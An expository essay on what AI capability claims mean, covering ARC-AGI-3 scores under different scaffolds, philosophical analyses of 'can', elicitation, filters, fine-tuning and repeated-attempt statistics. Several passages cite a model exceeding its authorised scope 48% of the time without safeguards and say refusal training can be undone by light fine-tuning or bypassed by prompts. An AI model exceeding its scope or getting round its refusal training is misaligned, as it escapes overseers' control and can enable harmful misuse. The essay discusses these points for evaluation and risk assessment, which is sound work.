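# Matching AI capability claims to the decisions they inform

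## What the word "can" leaves open

A capability claim is a statement that an AI system can or cannot do a task, such as repairing software or guiding a novice through a laboratory procedure. Companies make these claims about their products, governments use them to judge the risk of misuse, economists use them to forecast effects on jobs, and some laws depend on them. Almost none of these claims is about the model alone. The prompts, the tools, the computing budget, the filters around the model and the user's skill all affect the result, and together they are the conditions of the claim. Two people who accept every published test result can still disagree about what a model can do because they have different conditions in mind.

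ARC-AGI-3, a test that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, is a clear example. It consists of puzzle games without instructions. At each turn the model receives a grid of coloured cells and a list of legal moves, and it has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard setup.

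The setups differ mainly in what the model retains. ARC Prize described both in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* in September 2026, when it tested an earlier Astra model. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses the record when a game runs long.

The choice of setup changes which model is ahead. On the standard setup, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2%, according to Faisal. ARC Prize's *Results* page has a single ARC-AGI-3 column, in which Astra leads with 100% and Fable 5.2 has 97.72%. That column seems to show the adapted score wherever a model has one, since it lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46%, while the model's standard score is 49.8%.

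The data fit two descriptions of what Astra can do. One is that its capability is 100% and the standard setup lowers its score by about 30 points, and the other is that 70.3% is the model's own work and the rest comes from outside help.

### Possible situations and fixed facts

The philosopher David Lewis (1976) and the linguist Angelika Kratzer (1977) proposed that "S can do X" is true when S does X in at least one possible situation compatible with certain facts about the actual world, where the context of the conversation determines which facts. *Ability and possibility* (Schwarz 2020) illustrates this with Kratzer's sentence "Hydrangeas can grow here", which is true if the local soil and climate are compatible with hydrangeas growing, whether or not anyone has planted one.

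A little notation helps. Let F be the facts that the context holds fixed, and W(F) the set of possible situations in which all of those facts obtain. Then:

S can do X, relative to F, if and only if S does X in at least one situation in W(F).

Adding facts to F removes situations from W(F), so it can turn a true "can" claim into a false one, but never the reverse.

Lewis's own example was speaking Finnish. An ape cannot do it, because its larynx and nervous system rule it out. Lewis's larynx and nervous system allowed it, but he had never learned the language. "Lewis can speak Finnish" is therefore true if the context fixes only facts about anatomy and false if it also fixes his lack of lessons, even though the facts about Lewis are the same in both cases.

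Lewis used the example to address a puzzle about a time traveller, Tim, who goes back to kill his own grandfather. Tim can do it relative to the facts about his gun and his aim, but not relative to the fact that his grandfather survived to have children. If every fact is held fixed, including the outcome, nobody can do anything except what they actually do, so a capability claim is informative only if it leaves some things free to vary.

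Suppose a model can finish a certain game only by writing a search program and running it. If we fix only the model's weights (the numbers set by training), then in some possible situations it has a code interpreter and finishes the game, so it can finish the game. If we also specify that it has no interpreter, no such situation remains, so it can't. ARC Prize also tested GPT-6 Astra in a similar case, a setup named PRO-LONG that included a sandbox for running code. The model wrote itself a maze solver, then added modules for combat and for moving patrols. ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, and points out that its human testers had no code interpreter.

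In ordinary English, an if-clause can state such conditions. Schwarz's blog post *Ifs and cans* considers the sentence "Fred can dance if nobody's watching". The if-clause narrows the situations under consideration to those in which Fred is alone. Fred dances in some of these, and in none where people are watching, so "Fred can dance if nobody's watching" and "Fred can't dance if people are watching" are both true. Similarly, "Astra can clear every game if the setup keeps its reasoning" can be true even if Astra falls short when the setup discards its reasoning. A sentence with no if-clause is harder to interpret. On Schwarz's account, "Fred can dance" follows from the longer sentence unless the conversation had already ruled out the situations in which Fred is alone. A speaker and a listener may easily differ about what they have ruled out.

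Philosophers draw a related distinction between general and specific ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* entry describes a trained tennis player who is miles from any court and has no racquet. She still has the general ability to serve but lacks the specific ability, which also requires a racquet, a ball and a court. A model without its tools is in much the same position, although there may be less evidence that it has the general ability. The player has served many times, whereas a tester may never have seen the model succeed with any tools.

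### The conditions around a language model

When we say a person can do something, we usually hold fixed some facts about their anatomy, training or opportunity. The facts we might hold fixed for a language model are different, and testers have names for them.

A scaffold (ARC Prize and others also say "harness") is the software around a model that lets it plan, keep notes, use tools and act over many steps. Changing the scaffold can greatly change a model's score even when its weights stay the same. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July 2026, scored 13.3% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games with the official scaffold. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the failure to two features of that scaffold. It discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time, and it dropped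 the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When the scaffold kept the reasoning and summarised the old record, Sol scored 38.3%. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, then built a scaffold in which the model writes each game's mechanics as a program, checks the program against what happens, and uses it to plan. Sol reached 95.35%, though part of that last gain came from the scoring, because the team reran at a higher reasoning setting any game that scored below 80 and kept the better result.

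Elicitation is the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can, for example by writing a better scaffold or finding a better prompt. The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance measured in a test and the performance that more elicitation would have produced. In July, a reader who knew only the 13.3% could not tell that the gap was more than 80 points. The user's skill matters too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, judges GPT-6.2 Astra highly useful to people who know how to draw out its intelligence, but notably bad at working out what its user wants.

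Fine-tuning means further training of an existing model on chosen examples or tasks. Unlike a scaffold, it changes the weights. It corresponds to the Finnish lessons, since a model that fails at a task today may be able to do it in the sense that Lewis could speak Finnish, if modest training would be enough. The speaker has to decide whether the retrained model is still "the model" that a claim was about.

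Test-time compute is the computing a model uses while answering, as opposed to while its developer trains it. Developers often let users adjust it through a "reasoning effort" setting. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at six settings on both scaffolds:

| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Adapted scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
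| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |

On the standard scaffold, the reasoning setting affects this model's score a great deal, though more reasoning doesn't always help (the model scored higher with none than with a little). On the adapted scaffold, scores differ by only a point or so between settings, which may well be noise. How much extra reasoning adds to the score therefore depends on the scaffold. A higher setting also doesn't always cost more. On the standard scaffold, the run at maximum effort cost about $26,000, while the run with no reasoning cost about $50,000.

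Finally, test results may or may not include the effect of safeguards, which are the refusal training, filters and monitoring that developers add to stop harmful use. For example, OpenAI reported in its *GPT-6 Astra* announcement that GPT-5.6 Sol, when tested on difficult or impossible tasks, exceeded its authorised scope 48% of the time "without production safeguards". The shipped product has protections that the tested model lacked, so a customer might see a different rate.

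### The objection from luck

Being able to do something seems to require more than the mere possibility of doing it. A child throwing a dart for the first time might hit the bullseye, since nothing about the child's arm or eyesight rules it out, but few people would say that the child can hit it. Schwarz gives the example of Maisy, who wants to open a safe but doesn't know its ten-digit combination. She is physically able to dial the right digits, and dialling them would open the safe. The Lewis and Kratzer analysis therefore seems to imply that she can open it, while most speakers would say that she can't. Holding more facts fixed, such as her ignorance of the combination, does not obviously help, because someone who doesn't know the combination could still dial it by chance.

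The objection is worse for language models than for people. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, normally drawing each at random from a distribution that gives every token in its vocabulary a probability above zero. The probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it is also above zero. Unless the settings cut off unlikely tokens, there is a possible run in which a tiny, badly trained model prints a correct proof of a famous theorem. If one possible run were enough, nearly every claim that a model can produce some text would be true, which would make such claims useless.

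Schwarz keeps the analysis but adds that context, besides fixing facts, restricts what counts as performing the act. When people ask whether Maisy can open the safe, accidental openings usually don't count, so there is no relevant situation in which she opens it. In other conversations, accidents do count. For example, "Usain Bolt can run 100 meters in 9.58 seconds" is true even though Bolt could not choose to hit exactly that time. Schwarz calls the weaker ability "effective" and the stronger one "transparent". As a first approximation, a person has the transparent ability when deciding to do the thing would be enough to do it, which requires knowing what to do.

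Some philosophers reject this repair and conclude that "can" has a separate sense for agents, while others prefer a conditional analysis, on which S can do X if S would do X on trying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats Kratzer's work as foundational but its application to the abilities of agents as an open question. Schwarz's version has the advantage that a single rule covers people, phones that can connect to a network and steel that can withstand 1,000 °C, so nobody has to settle whether a language model has intentions before saying what it can do.

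The transparent reading mentions deciding and knowing, so it does not apply neatly to models. Testers instead use a success rule, which states what counts as doing the task and how often the model must do it. ARC-AGI-3 has a demanding rule that compares the number of moves a model makes on each level with the median among people who completed that level, so a model that finds the solution after thousands of random moves gets little credit.

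How often a model succeeds is a separate question from how well it performs. A model that succeeds in 1% of attempts fails any rule that requires reliable success on the first try, but over 100 independent attempts it has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. That is useful if the user can recognise a success, as when trying to open a safe. It is much less useful to a patient who has 100 conflicting diagnoses and can't tell which is right.

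### Where the semantics stops

The analysis of "can" explains how 100% and 70.3% can both be correct, but not which facts to hold fixed. ARC Prize and OpenAI disagree about that. ARC Prize wants the same minimal interface for every company's model, to compare like with like, and believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games with that interface. OpenAI recommends testing with the settings of its own products, because those best match real use. A researcher ranking models has good reason to follow ARC Prize, while OpenAI's advice is the better guide for a customer deciding whether to build on its service.

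Mixing the two answers neither question. When GPT-6 Astra came out, OpenAI announced that it "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score", and many reports compared that figure with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the 99.9% came from the adapted scaffold and the 7.8% from the standard one, and acknowledges that the outlet's own launch coverage made the same comparison. On the standard scaffold, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. The like-for-like gain was therefore about 55 points, which is still very large but smaller than the 92 points the launch coverage implied.

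Other decisions require fixing other facts. A shop owner choosing a chatbot needs to know about default use, meaning the product as shipped, used by ordinary users with no special effort. A security official is concerned with a threat actor, a person or group assumed to be trying to misuse the model with certain skills, access and money, who may spend months on elicitation. Both will ask whether the model can do something, but the right answer for one may be wrong for the other, so the decision that the claim informs has to determine the conditions.

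## Separating a model from the conditions it is tested in

To choose the conditions for a capability claim, we first need to know what counts as a condition and what is part of the model. It isn't obvious whether GPT-6 Astra includes its content filters, for example, or the memory that the adapted scaffold preserves. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin give one detailed answer in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* Roughly, they hold that a model can do a task if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) draws on this definition to explain what capability evaluations measure.

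### Where the model ends

Harding and Sharadin's running example is Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. To find out, we need a task measure (they call it an "operationalisation construct") that specifies which problems to set and what counts as solving them. We could have Kevin judge vases one at a time, or have him list the features that give a forgery away. A poor choice of measure can make the results useless. If we test him only on vases from the Yuan dynasty, we learn about his ability to judge Ming vases only to the extent that the two kinds are similar.

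Each problem is a query. For Kevin it is a vase, and for a model that does addition it might be the pair of numbers 23 and 34. A prompt has to turn the pair into an input, such as "What is 23 + 34?", and many other prompts would work. The prompt is one of the background conditions, along with everything else about the test that could affect the result. Kevin's background conditions include the lighting, how long he has with each vase and whether he may pick it up.

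A language model is harder to separate from its surroundings than Kevin is from the lighting. Its core is a function that takes a list of tokens and scores each token that could come next. Developers add a tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, and a sampling procedure, which uses the scores to pick the next token. Companies then add instructions, filters and tools, often where the user can't see them. Harding and Sharadin count only the core function, meaning its weights and architecture, as the model and treat everything else as a condition.

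They admit that this is largely a convention, and they defend it with a "fixed point" rule, under which whatever stays the same across all evaluations of a model counts as part of the model. Testers vary prompts, sampling and scaffolds, so these are conditions. Developers train a model with a particular tokenizer, but the tokenizer also counts as a condition because some researchers have improved scores by splitting the text differently. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) gives another reason to keep the tokenizer separate. A model may receive "strawberry" as the three tokens "str", "aw" and "berry", without direct access to the letters. If it then fails a question about the spelling, the failure is more like a problem of perception than of reasoning.

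A weakness of the fixed point rule is that its answer depends on whose evaluations we count. An outside tester who can reach a model only through the company's website never varies the filter, so by that tester's evaluations the filter is part of the model. The company's own staff can switch it off, which makes it a condition. Complex scaffolds raise a similar problem. Harding and Sharadin would say that a sufficiently complex scaffold changes the architecture and so creates a new model, but they don't say how complex it has to be. It is therefore unclear whether the scaffold that took GPT-5.6 Sol to 95.35% on ARC-AGI-3 drew out a capability of Sol's or created a new model.

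In *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026) hold that the bare model, the model with its filters and the full product are different systems with different capabilities, and that no choice among them is right for every purpose. Testers should state which system they measured. That seems a better policy than looking for a single boundary, since it does not depend on what other testers happen to vary.

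### Success for the wrong reason

The crudest way to test a capability is to try one query under one set of conditions. Kevin could pass such a test by guessing, so we need many queries. He could also fail because the room is dark, even though he is as good a judge of vases as ever, so we need to allow for other conditions. Making both repairs gives what Harding and Sharadin call the orthodox definition, which they believe most people in machine learning use:

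M can do X if and only if there is some set of background conditions in which M reliably does X across the queries.

This definition adds reliability to the Lewis and Kratzer analysis, and so rules out most lucky successes. Harding and Sharadin still reject it, arguing that even reliable success can be a coincidence. Kevin may have seen all the test vases with their labels before and remembered which were forgeries. Or the forgeries may happen to be the most worn vases, and he may be sorting them by wear.

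Models have memorised test data and relied on shortcuts. Kıcıman and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard dataset for testing causal reasoning. BERT, an early language model, scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. McCoy and colleagues showed in 2019 that three shortcuts explained much of this, including one that accepted a conclusion if it shared enough words with the premises. When the researchers wrote examples on which the shortcuts gave wrong answers, BERT's performance fell.

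The orthodox definition also allows rigged conditions. If the prompt for every query contains the answer, then any model that can copy text will reliably "solve" every problem. Harding and Sharadin therefore add a condition, in what they call the conditional analysis of model abilities:

A model can do X if and only if there is some set of background conditions in which, reliably across the queries, the model does X if the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at doing X.

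Saying that a model "tries" to do X is shorthand for saying that this is the best explanation of its output. It doesn't assume that the model has intentions. Such an explanation is good to the extent that it predicts what the model would output given a different input, which a tester can check.

### The addition example

Harding and Sharadin propose checking whether an output is directed at a task by making relevant and irrelevant changes to the input. The output should change when the query changes (a relevant change) but not when only the wording does (an irrelevant change).

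Suppose a model answers 57 to each of three prompts. The first is "What is 23 + 34?" The second is the same question after an instruction to output 57 regardless of the question, and the third is the same question after an instruction to output a random number between 50 and 60.

| Prompt | Relevant change: 23 becomes 24 | Irrelevant change: "+" becomes "plus" | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
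| Plain question | output becomes 58 | output stays 57 | adding |
| "Output 57" | output stays 57 | output stays 57 | repeating a given number |
| "Output a random number" | output probably changes | output probably changes | picking at random |

Only the first pattern fits addition. The tester can also check the rival explanations directly. If the model is repeating a given number, replacing 57 in the instruction with 61 should make it output 61.

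If the model answers 56 to the plain question but its answers respond to both changes as they should, it has tried to add and failed. But the two changes alone are not enough to identify the task. A model that multiplied the numbers would answer 782, give a different answer if 23 became 24, and still answer 782 if "+" became "plus", so it would also pass both checks. To tell addition from multiplication, we need a change such as replacing 23 + 34 with 24 + 33, which leaves the sum at 57 but raises the product to 792. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge the general point that ruling out a rival explanation takes inputs for which the rival predicts a different result.

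They also acknowledge that the test doesn't suit every task. In translation, almost any change to the wording changes the query, so there may be no irrelevant changes to make. If two explanations predict the same outputs in all conditions, testers may have to look inside the model to tell them apart.

Shortcuts don't always count against a capability. Harding and Sharadin accept that if Kevin's shortcut gave the right answer for every vase, he could use it to detect forgeries. *Representation in large language models* (2025) makes the related point that BERT's high scores still need explaining, even if they don't show that it can reason.

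### The five-step protocol

Harding and Sharadin turn their definition into a procedure:

1. Fix a task measure and generate many queries.
2. Choose several sets of background conditions, and carry out steps 3 and 4 for each.
3. Turn each query into an input and record the model's output.
4. Using a test chosen in advance, such as the one above, discard every output that is not directed at the task.
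5. If there is a set of conditions in which the model reliably succeeds on the remaining queries, it can do the task. If there is no such set, it can't.

Step 4 is the unusual one. Suppose we give a chatbot 200 sums. It attempts 120, of which it gets 114 right, and it changes the subject on the other 80. An ordinary benchmark would score it at 57%, while the protocol gives 95%. If we ignore accidental successes, the two are related by

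P(success) = P(try) × P(success | try),

which here is 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57. The capability depends on the second factor alone.

The same split helps explain why elicitation techniques work. According to Harding and Sharadin, solved examples in the prompt raise the first factor, among other effects, because they show which task the user wants. Prompting for step-by-step reasoning raises the second.

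Other researchers have measured something like the first factor separately. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) studies propensities, which are systematic tendencies in a model's behaviour, such as aversion to risk. Its predictions of performance were better when they used both propensities and capabilities. Voudouris and colleagues distinguish capabilities, which show in how behaviour changes as a task gets harder, from propensities, which show in how behaviour changes with incentives, such as a user's attempt to justify a harmful request.

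If discarding outputs in step 4 left only five of the 200 sums, five correct answers would be weak evidence of the chatbot's ability, and Harding and Sharadin warn against drawing conclusions from so narrow a range. The remaining sums may also be unrepresentative. If the chatbot attempted the easy sums and avoided the hard ones, its score would overstate its ability.

Voudouris and colleagues would also object to the yes-or-no verdict in step 5. They compare capabilities to the fragility of glass, which we measure by finding the force at which the glass breaks. For arithmetic, they propose varying the number of steps, the length of the numbers and how much carrying is needed, then plotting how the probability of a correct answer changes. The protocol can handle this by treating each level of difficulty as a separate task. The curve is more informative, though, because "it can add" may be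 true for two-digit numbers and false for 20-digit ones.

### A model behind a perfect filter

Suppose a company puts its model behind a filter that catches all the malware the model writes. The product's users will never get malware, but the model still writes it, and anyone who runs the model without the filter can get it.

Harding and Sharadin describe this with two kinds of ability, much like the tennis player's general and specific abilities. The model keeps its generic ability to produce malware, which is the kind of ability their main definition describes. A deployment-specific ability is an ability to do the task in a particular setting, where some conditions are fixed. The model lacks the deployment-specific ability to produce malware because the filter is always on in that setting. For a chatbot on a website, usually only the prompt can vary, because users control nothing else.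 Some customer-service bots offer only a menu of questions, so even the prompt is fixed.

A risk assessor who says that the model can write malware and a school that says it can't may both be right. The assessor treats only the weights and architecture as fixed, while the school also treats the filter as fixed.

Real filters are less reliable. Voudouris and colleagues compare a filtered model to a fragile glass in a protective box, which can still break if someone shakes the box hard enough. They recommend studying both the model and the filter, so that measurements of each inform the other. The school may only need to know how often the filter fails in ordinary use, but the assessor also needs to know what the model would produce when the filter fails.

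The filter removes an ability, but a narrower setting can also add one. A model that has memorised the answers to a fixed set of questions lacks the generic ability to work them out. If users in a deployment only ever ask those questions, Harding and Sharadin would say the model has the deployment-specific ability. Similarly, an auctioneer who only handles vases Kevin has already seen could sensibly hire him to spot forgeries.

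Fixing more facts about the test conditions can make a "can" claim false but never true, because the model needs only one suitable set of conditions and fixing facts can only rule some sets out. Queries work differently because the model has to succeed across them, so removing difficult ones can make a false claim true.

### What fine-tuning shows about the original model

Harding and Sharadin identify a model by its weights and architecture, so they count a fine-tuned model as a new model. They see no difference in kind between fine-tuning a model and training a new one that starts from the old one's weights. If a tester fine-tunes a model on chemistry questions and the result passes a chemistry exam, they would credit the pass to the new model rather than the original.

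If a model shows an ability after fine-tuning that took very little computing compared with its original training, that can count as indirect evidence that the original model already had the ability. A small amount of fine-tuning could then replace a long search for the right prompt, and the amount needed could measure how hard the ability is to elicit.

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) develops a measure that could make "very little" more precise. It counts the bits of useful information that fine-tuning adds to the weights. Before the model trains on each example, it assigns a probability to the correct answer, and the lower that probability, the more bits it takes to record the answer. The sum is the number of bits needed to record the data while the model is still learning. The finished model could record the same data in fewer bits, and the excess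 description length is the difference between the two totals.

In a simplified case, a model is given 1,000 yes-or-no questions and starts by assigning each correct answer a probability of 50%, which is a loss of one bit per question. If it jumps to 99% after ten examples, the loss on each later answer is about 0.014 bits, and the total excess over that final level is about 10 bits. If the jump comes after 800 examples, the excess is about 790 bits. The first case looks more like eliciting an ability that was already there, and the second more like teaching a new one. Final accuracy wouldn't distinguish them, because both models end up at 99%.

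A model that can do a task after brief fine-tuning may not have been able to do it before. A gifted linguist might learn basic Finnish in a week, and a model that learns well from few examples could likewise acquire a new ability from a little training. As models get better at learning, success after a small amount of training becomes weaker evidence of what they could already do.

*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) calls a capability latent if prompting or steering (intervening on a model's internal activity) can bring it out, and absent if the model needs training to acquire it. If no prompt or steering could produce an ability but training on ten examples did, this definition would count the ability as absent before the training. Harding and Sharadin would take the same ten examples as a sign that the model probably already had it. For someone deciding whether to publish a model's weights,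 this classification matters less than how much the fine-tuning costs, since anyone who has the weights can pay for it.

### Training that removes every attempt

Developers often use human feedback to train models to refuse harmful requests. People compare outputs, and the training favours the kind they prefer. Harding and Sharadin argue that this usually leaves the model able to fulfil such requests but less likely to try. The training changes the weights relatively little, light fine-tuning can undo it, and some prompts bypass it.

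Suppose the training worked perfectly, so that no prompt could get the model to attempt hate speech. The model then seems no longer able to produce it, but "if it tried, it would succeed" might still be true. If so, the conditional analysis wrongly implies that the model can produce hate speech. The protocol doesn't help, because step 4 discards every output and leaves nothing to assess in step 5.

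Philosophers have raised the same problem for human abilities since the 1960s. A woman with a severe phobia might be able to pick up a spider if she tried, but be unable to bring herself to try. We have some idea of what her trying would involve, whereas a model's "trying" means only that a certain explanation best fits its output. If no output ever fits that explanation, it is hard to say what an attempt would be. Harding and Sharadin are unsure whether it is true in this case that the model would succeed if it tried.

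They suggest a possible fix, borrowed from work on human abilities. A model can do X only if it has a practically available action that would typically lead to it doing X if it tried. An action is available to the extent that the model is likely to produce text that carries it out. The perfectly trained model has no available action that leads to hate speech, so it lacks the ability to produce it.

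The repair gives the intuitive answer but fits poorly with what Harding and Sharadin say about fine-tuning. If a few examples were enough to bring the hate speech back, that would be indirect evidence that the perfectly trained model had the ability all along. One could reply that the few examples restored a missing ability. But then success after a little fine-tuning is weaker evidence about what the original model could do, especially for models whose developers have trained them to refuse.

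Voudouris and colleagues suggest that when a model never attempts a dangerous task, testers could measure its performance on harmless tasks that make similar demands and extrapolate, much as engineers estimate the strength of a material without breaking it. The accuracy of the extrapolation depends on how well the tasks match, and they consider the main scientific difficulty to be finding demands that harmless and dangerous tasks share.

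### How much effort counts

Like the orthodox definition, the conditional analysis requires only that suitable conditions exist, however long it would take to find them. This causes trouble in practice, because a prompt that nobody would discover in ten years of searching counts as much as one that a beginner would type.

This makes it much easier to show that a model can do something than that it can't. Success under one set of conditions proves the ability, but failure under the several sets in step 2 doesn't rule it out, because a better set may always be missing. GPT-5.6 Sol's low score with ARC-AGI-3's official scaffold is an example. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also says it is particularly hard to show that an AI system lacks a capability, because success depends heavily on the examples chosen, the instructions and the user's skill.

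Other definitions of capability limit the search. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sorts tasks by a model's probability of solving them within a computing budget. Tasks with a probability near zero are out of reach, while those above a chosen threshold count as capabilities. The model solves the tasks in between unreliably. *The Master Key Hypothesis* instead averages performance over a range of prompts and requires the average to stay above a baseline when the wording changes slightly.

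Judging a model by its best prompt or by its average across prompts can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose a model solves 95% of problems with one prompt out of a hundred and none with the others. On Harding and Sharadin's definition, it can solve them, as long as the successful outputs are directed at the task. If all hundred prompts are equally likely, its average is just under 1%, which would fall below almost any useful baseline. The average is a better guide for someone who picks a prompt at random, and the 95% is a better guide for someone with time to try all hundred.

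## Working out the test conditions from the decision

Test conditions should match what the people whose behaviour matters to the decision can and will do. The choice between a model's best prompt and its average prompt is one case of this principle. Often those people are not the ones deciding. An official judging whether a company may release a model has to consider what attackers would do with it, and a head teacher buying a chatbot has to consider how pupils would use it.

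### Five questions

To turn the principle into a list of conditions, we can ask who acts, what they can change, with what budget, over what period, and what counts as success. Typical answers differ a lot between decisions:

| Question | Is this model too dangerous to release? | Should our firm buy this product? | Does training method A beat method B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts? | attackers with stated skills | the firm's own staff | the experimenters |
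| What can they change? | prompts, tools and scaffold, plus the weights if the company publishes them | prompts and the product's own settings | only the training method |
| With what budget? | whatever they could raise and would think worth spending | a few minutes per task | the same stated amount for both models |
| Over what period? | as long as anyone can get the model | the length of the contract | the length of the experiment |
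| What counts as success? | often one usable result | a correct result nearly every time | a scoring rule chosen in advance |

In the notation of the Lewis and Kratzer analysis, the answers determine F, the facts we hold fixed.

The period a decision covers is easy to overlook. Better scaffolds raised GPT-5.6 Sol's ARC-AGI-3 score by more than 80 points without any change to its weights. If a company hosts its own model, it can respond to such a gain by tightening a filter or withdrawing the model. Once it has published the weights, it can do neither, so the decision to publish has to allow for scaffolds that nobody has written yet.

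What people can do with a model sometimes differs from what they will do. A criminal group could spend a million dollars fine-tuning a model to write phishing emails, but it won't if a free template works as well. Office staff could write elaborate prompts, but most won't. What people will do matters more for a purchase, while what they can do matters more for misuse, because attackers look for whatever works and will change their approach if a safeguard blocks it.

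### A maximum, an average and a fixed point

Let p(c) be the model's success rate at a task in conditions c. The three decisions in the table use p(c) in different ways:

- For misuse, we need the highest p(c) among the conditions within the attacker's reach. If R is the set of those conditions, this is max p(c) over all c in R.
- For a purchase, we need the average of p(c), weighted by how people use the product. If w(c) is the share of use that takes place in conditions c, this is the sum of w(c) × p(c).
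- For a scientific comparison, we need p(c\*) for each model, where c\* is one set of conditions that the researchers specify.

In an invented example, the task is to find a security flaw in a small program. A firm checking its own code might want to do this, as might an attacker targeting someone else's.

| Conditions | Success rate | Share of the firm's use |
|---|---|---|
| Default chat | 30% | 70% |
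| With tools | 45% | 25% |
| Expert scaffold | 65% | 5% |
| Fine-tuned | 80% | 0% |

The firm should expect 0.70 × 30 + 0.25 × 45 + 0.05 × 65 + 0 × 80 = 35.5%. For an attacker who can build an expert scaffold, the relevant figure is 65% without access to the weights and 80% with it. A researcher who specified "with tools" would report 45%, and could compare it only with another model's result under the same conditions. All of these figures describe the same model, except the 80%, which describes a fine-tuned version of it.

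Improvements also affect the formulas differently. If the developer doubles the default chat rate to 60%, the firm's average rises by 21 points and the attacker's maximum doesn't change. A better expert scaffold that raises the 65% rate to 100% would increase the maximum without the weights by 35 points, but the firm's average by less than two. A new version could therefore be far more useful to a skilled attacker while the developer truthfully reports that it is barely more useful to ordinary customers.

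An agent's average success rate also depends on how often people bring it each task. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, describe an agent that succeeds 20% of the time on one task and 80% on another. Its average is 35% if 75% of requests are for the first task, and 65% if 75% are for the second.

Models' scores can vary enough between types of task to change which product a firm should buy. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave models 507 business tasks, such as changing a reservation or updating an insurance claim, and ran each task 20 times. Claude Opus 5 averaged 66.5% and GPT-5.4 averaged 65.4%, which is too close to tell which is better. But on travel and hospitality tasks, GPT-5.4 scored 68% and Opus 5 only 50%, so a hotel chain that went by the overall average might well pick the wrong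 model.

Milletarì and Kundu point out that running the same tasks more often doesn't fix an unrepresentative mix of tasks. It can also make an average look more precise than it is. In their simulated test of 20 tasks with 20 attempts at each, the standard error (the typical size of a chance error in the average) was about 7.3 percentage points, but treating the 400 attempts as 400 separate tasks gave an estimate of 2.5 points.

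### More than one attempt

The answer to "what counts as success?" often involves repetition. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

P(at least one success in n attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

P(success in all k attempts) = pᵏ

With p = 0.3 and n = 10, the first formula gives 97%, so in the invented example, an attacker with no special skill who tries the default chat ten times is more likely to find the flaw than an expert who runs the scaffold once, as long as the attacker can recognise a correct answer. With p = 0.95 and k = 10, the second formula gives 60%, so a product that gets an invoice right 95% of the time has about a 40% chance of making at least one mistake in ten invoices.

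Researchers call these quantities pass@k and pass^k. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) recommends using both, because a large gap between them suggests that the agent's success depends heavily on chance.

The formulas fail if we apply them to an average over tasks of different difficulty. Claude Opus 5 averaged 66.5%, so the second formula predicts that it would succeed in all 20 attempts on about 0.03% of tasks, but Li and colleagues found that it did so on 47.5%. The first formula overestimates the chance of at least one success. Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller open-weight model, averaged 51.7%, so the formula predicts at least one success in 20 attempts on almost every task, but the model had none on about 11% of them.

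As an extreme example, suppose a model always succeeds on half the tasks and never on the other half. Its average success rate is 50%. The share of tasks on which it succeeds 20 times out of 20 is also 50%, as is the share on which it succeeds at least once. Repetition makes no difference because all the variation is between tasks. Milletarì and Kundu therefore apply the formulas to each task separately and then average the results.

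Even for a single task, testers have only an estimate of p. If 10 of 20 attempts succeeded, squaring the observed 50% suggests a 25% chance of two successes in a row. Squaring gives a slightly high answer on average, because chance errors in the estimate don't cancel when we square it. The standard correction is to calculate the share of all pairs of attempts in which both succeeded. The 20 attempts make 190 pairs, and both attempts succeeded in 45 of them, or about 24%.

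Independence can also fail because one attempt affects the next. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the usual estimates assume earlier attempts leave the outside world unchanged. Li and colleagues ensured this by resetting the database before each attempt, but a real firm can't reset a customer's account after an agent has refunded the wrong order. Similarly, an attacker may be locked out after three failed logins, or may learn enough from the error messages to have a better chance on the fourth.

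A model that fails every attempt in a test may still be able to do the task. If its true success rate is 5%, there is about a 36% chance that 20 attempts will all fail, and a tester might then report that the model can't do the task. An attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have an over 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

Running a model repeatedly also can't replace testing a fine-tuned version. Milletarì and Kundu stress that pass@k neither predicts nor limits what a model could do after further training. In their comparison, reinforcement learning on business tasks raised Qwen3.8-27B's average on a single attempt from 51.7% to 60.8%, but with 20 attempts the original and retrained models performed almost equally well. The training was valuable to a firm that needs the right result first time, but would have made little difference to someone who could try 20 times and keep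 the best result.

### Why validity depends on use

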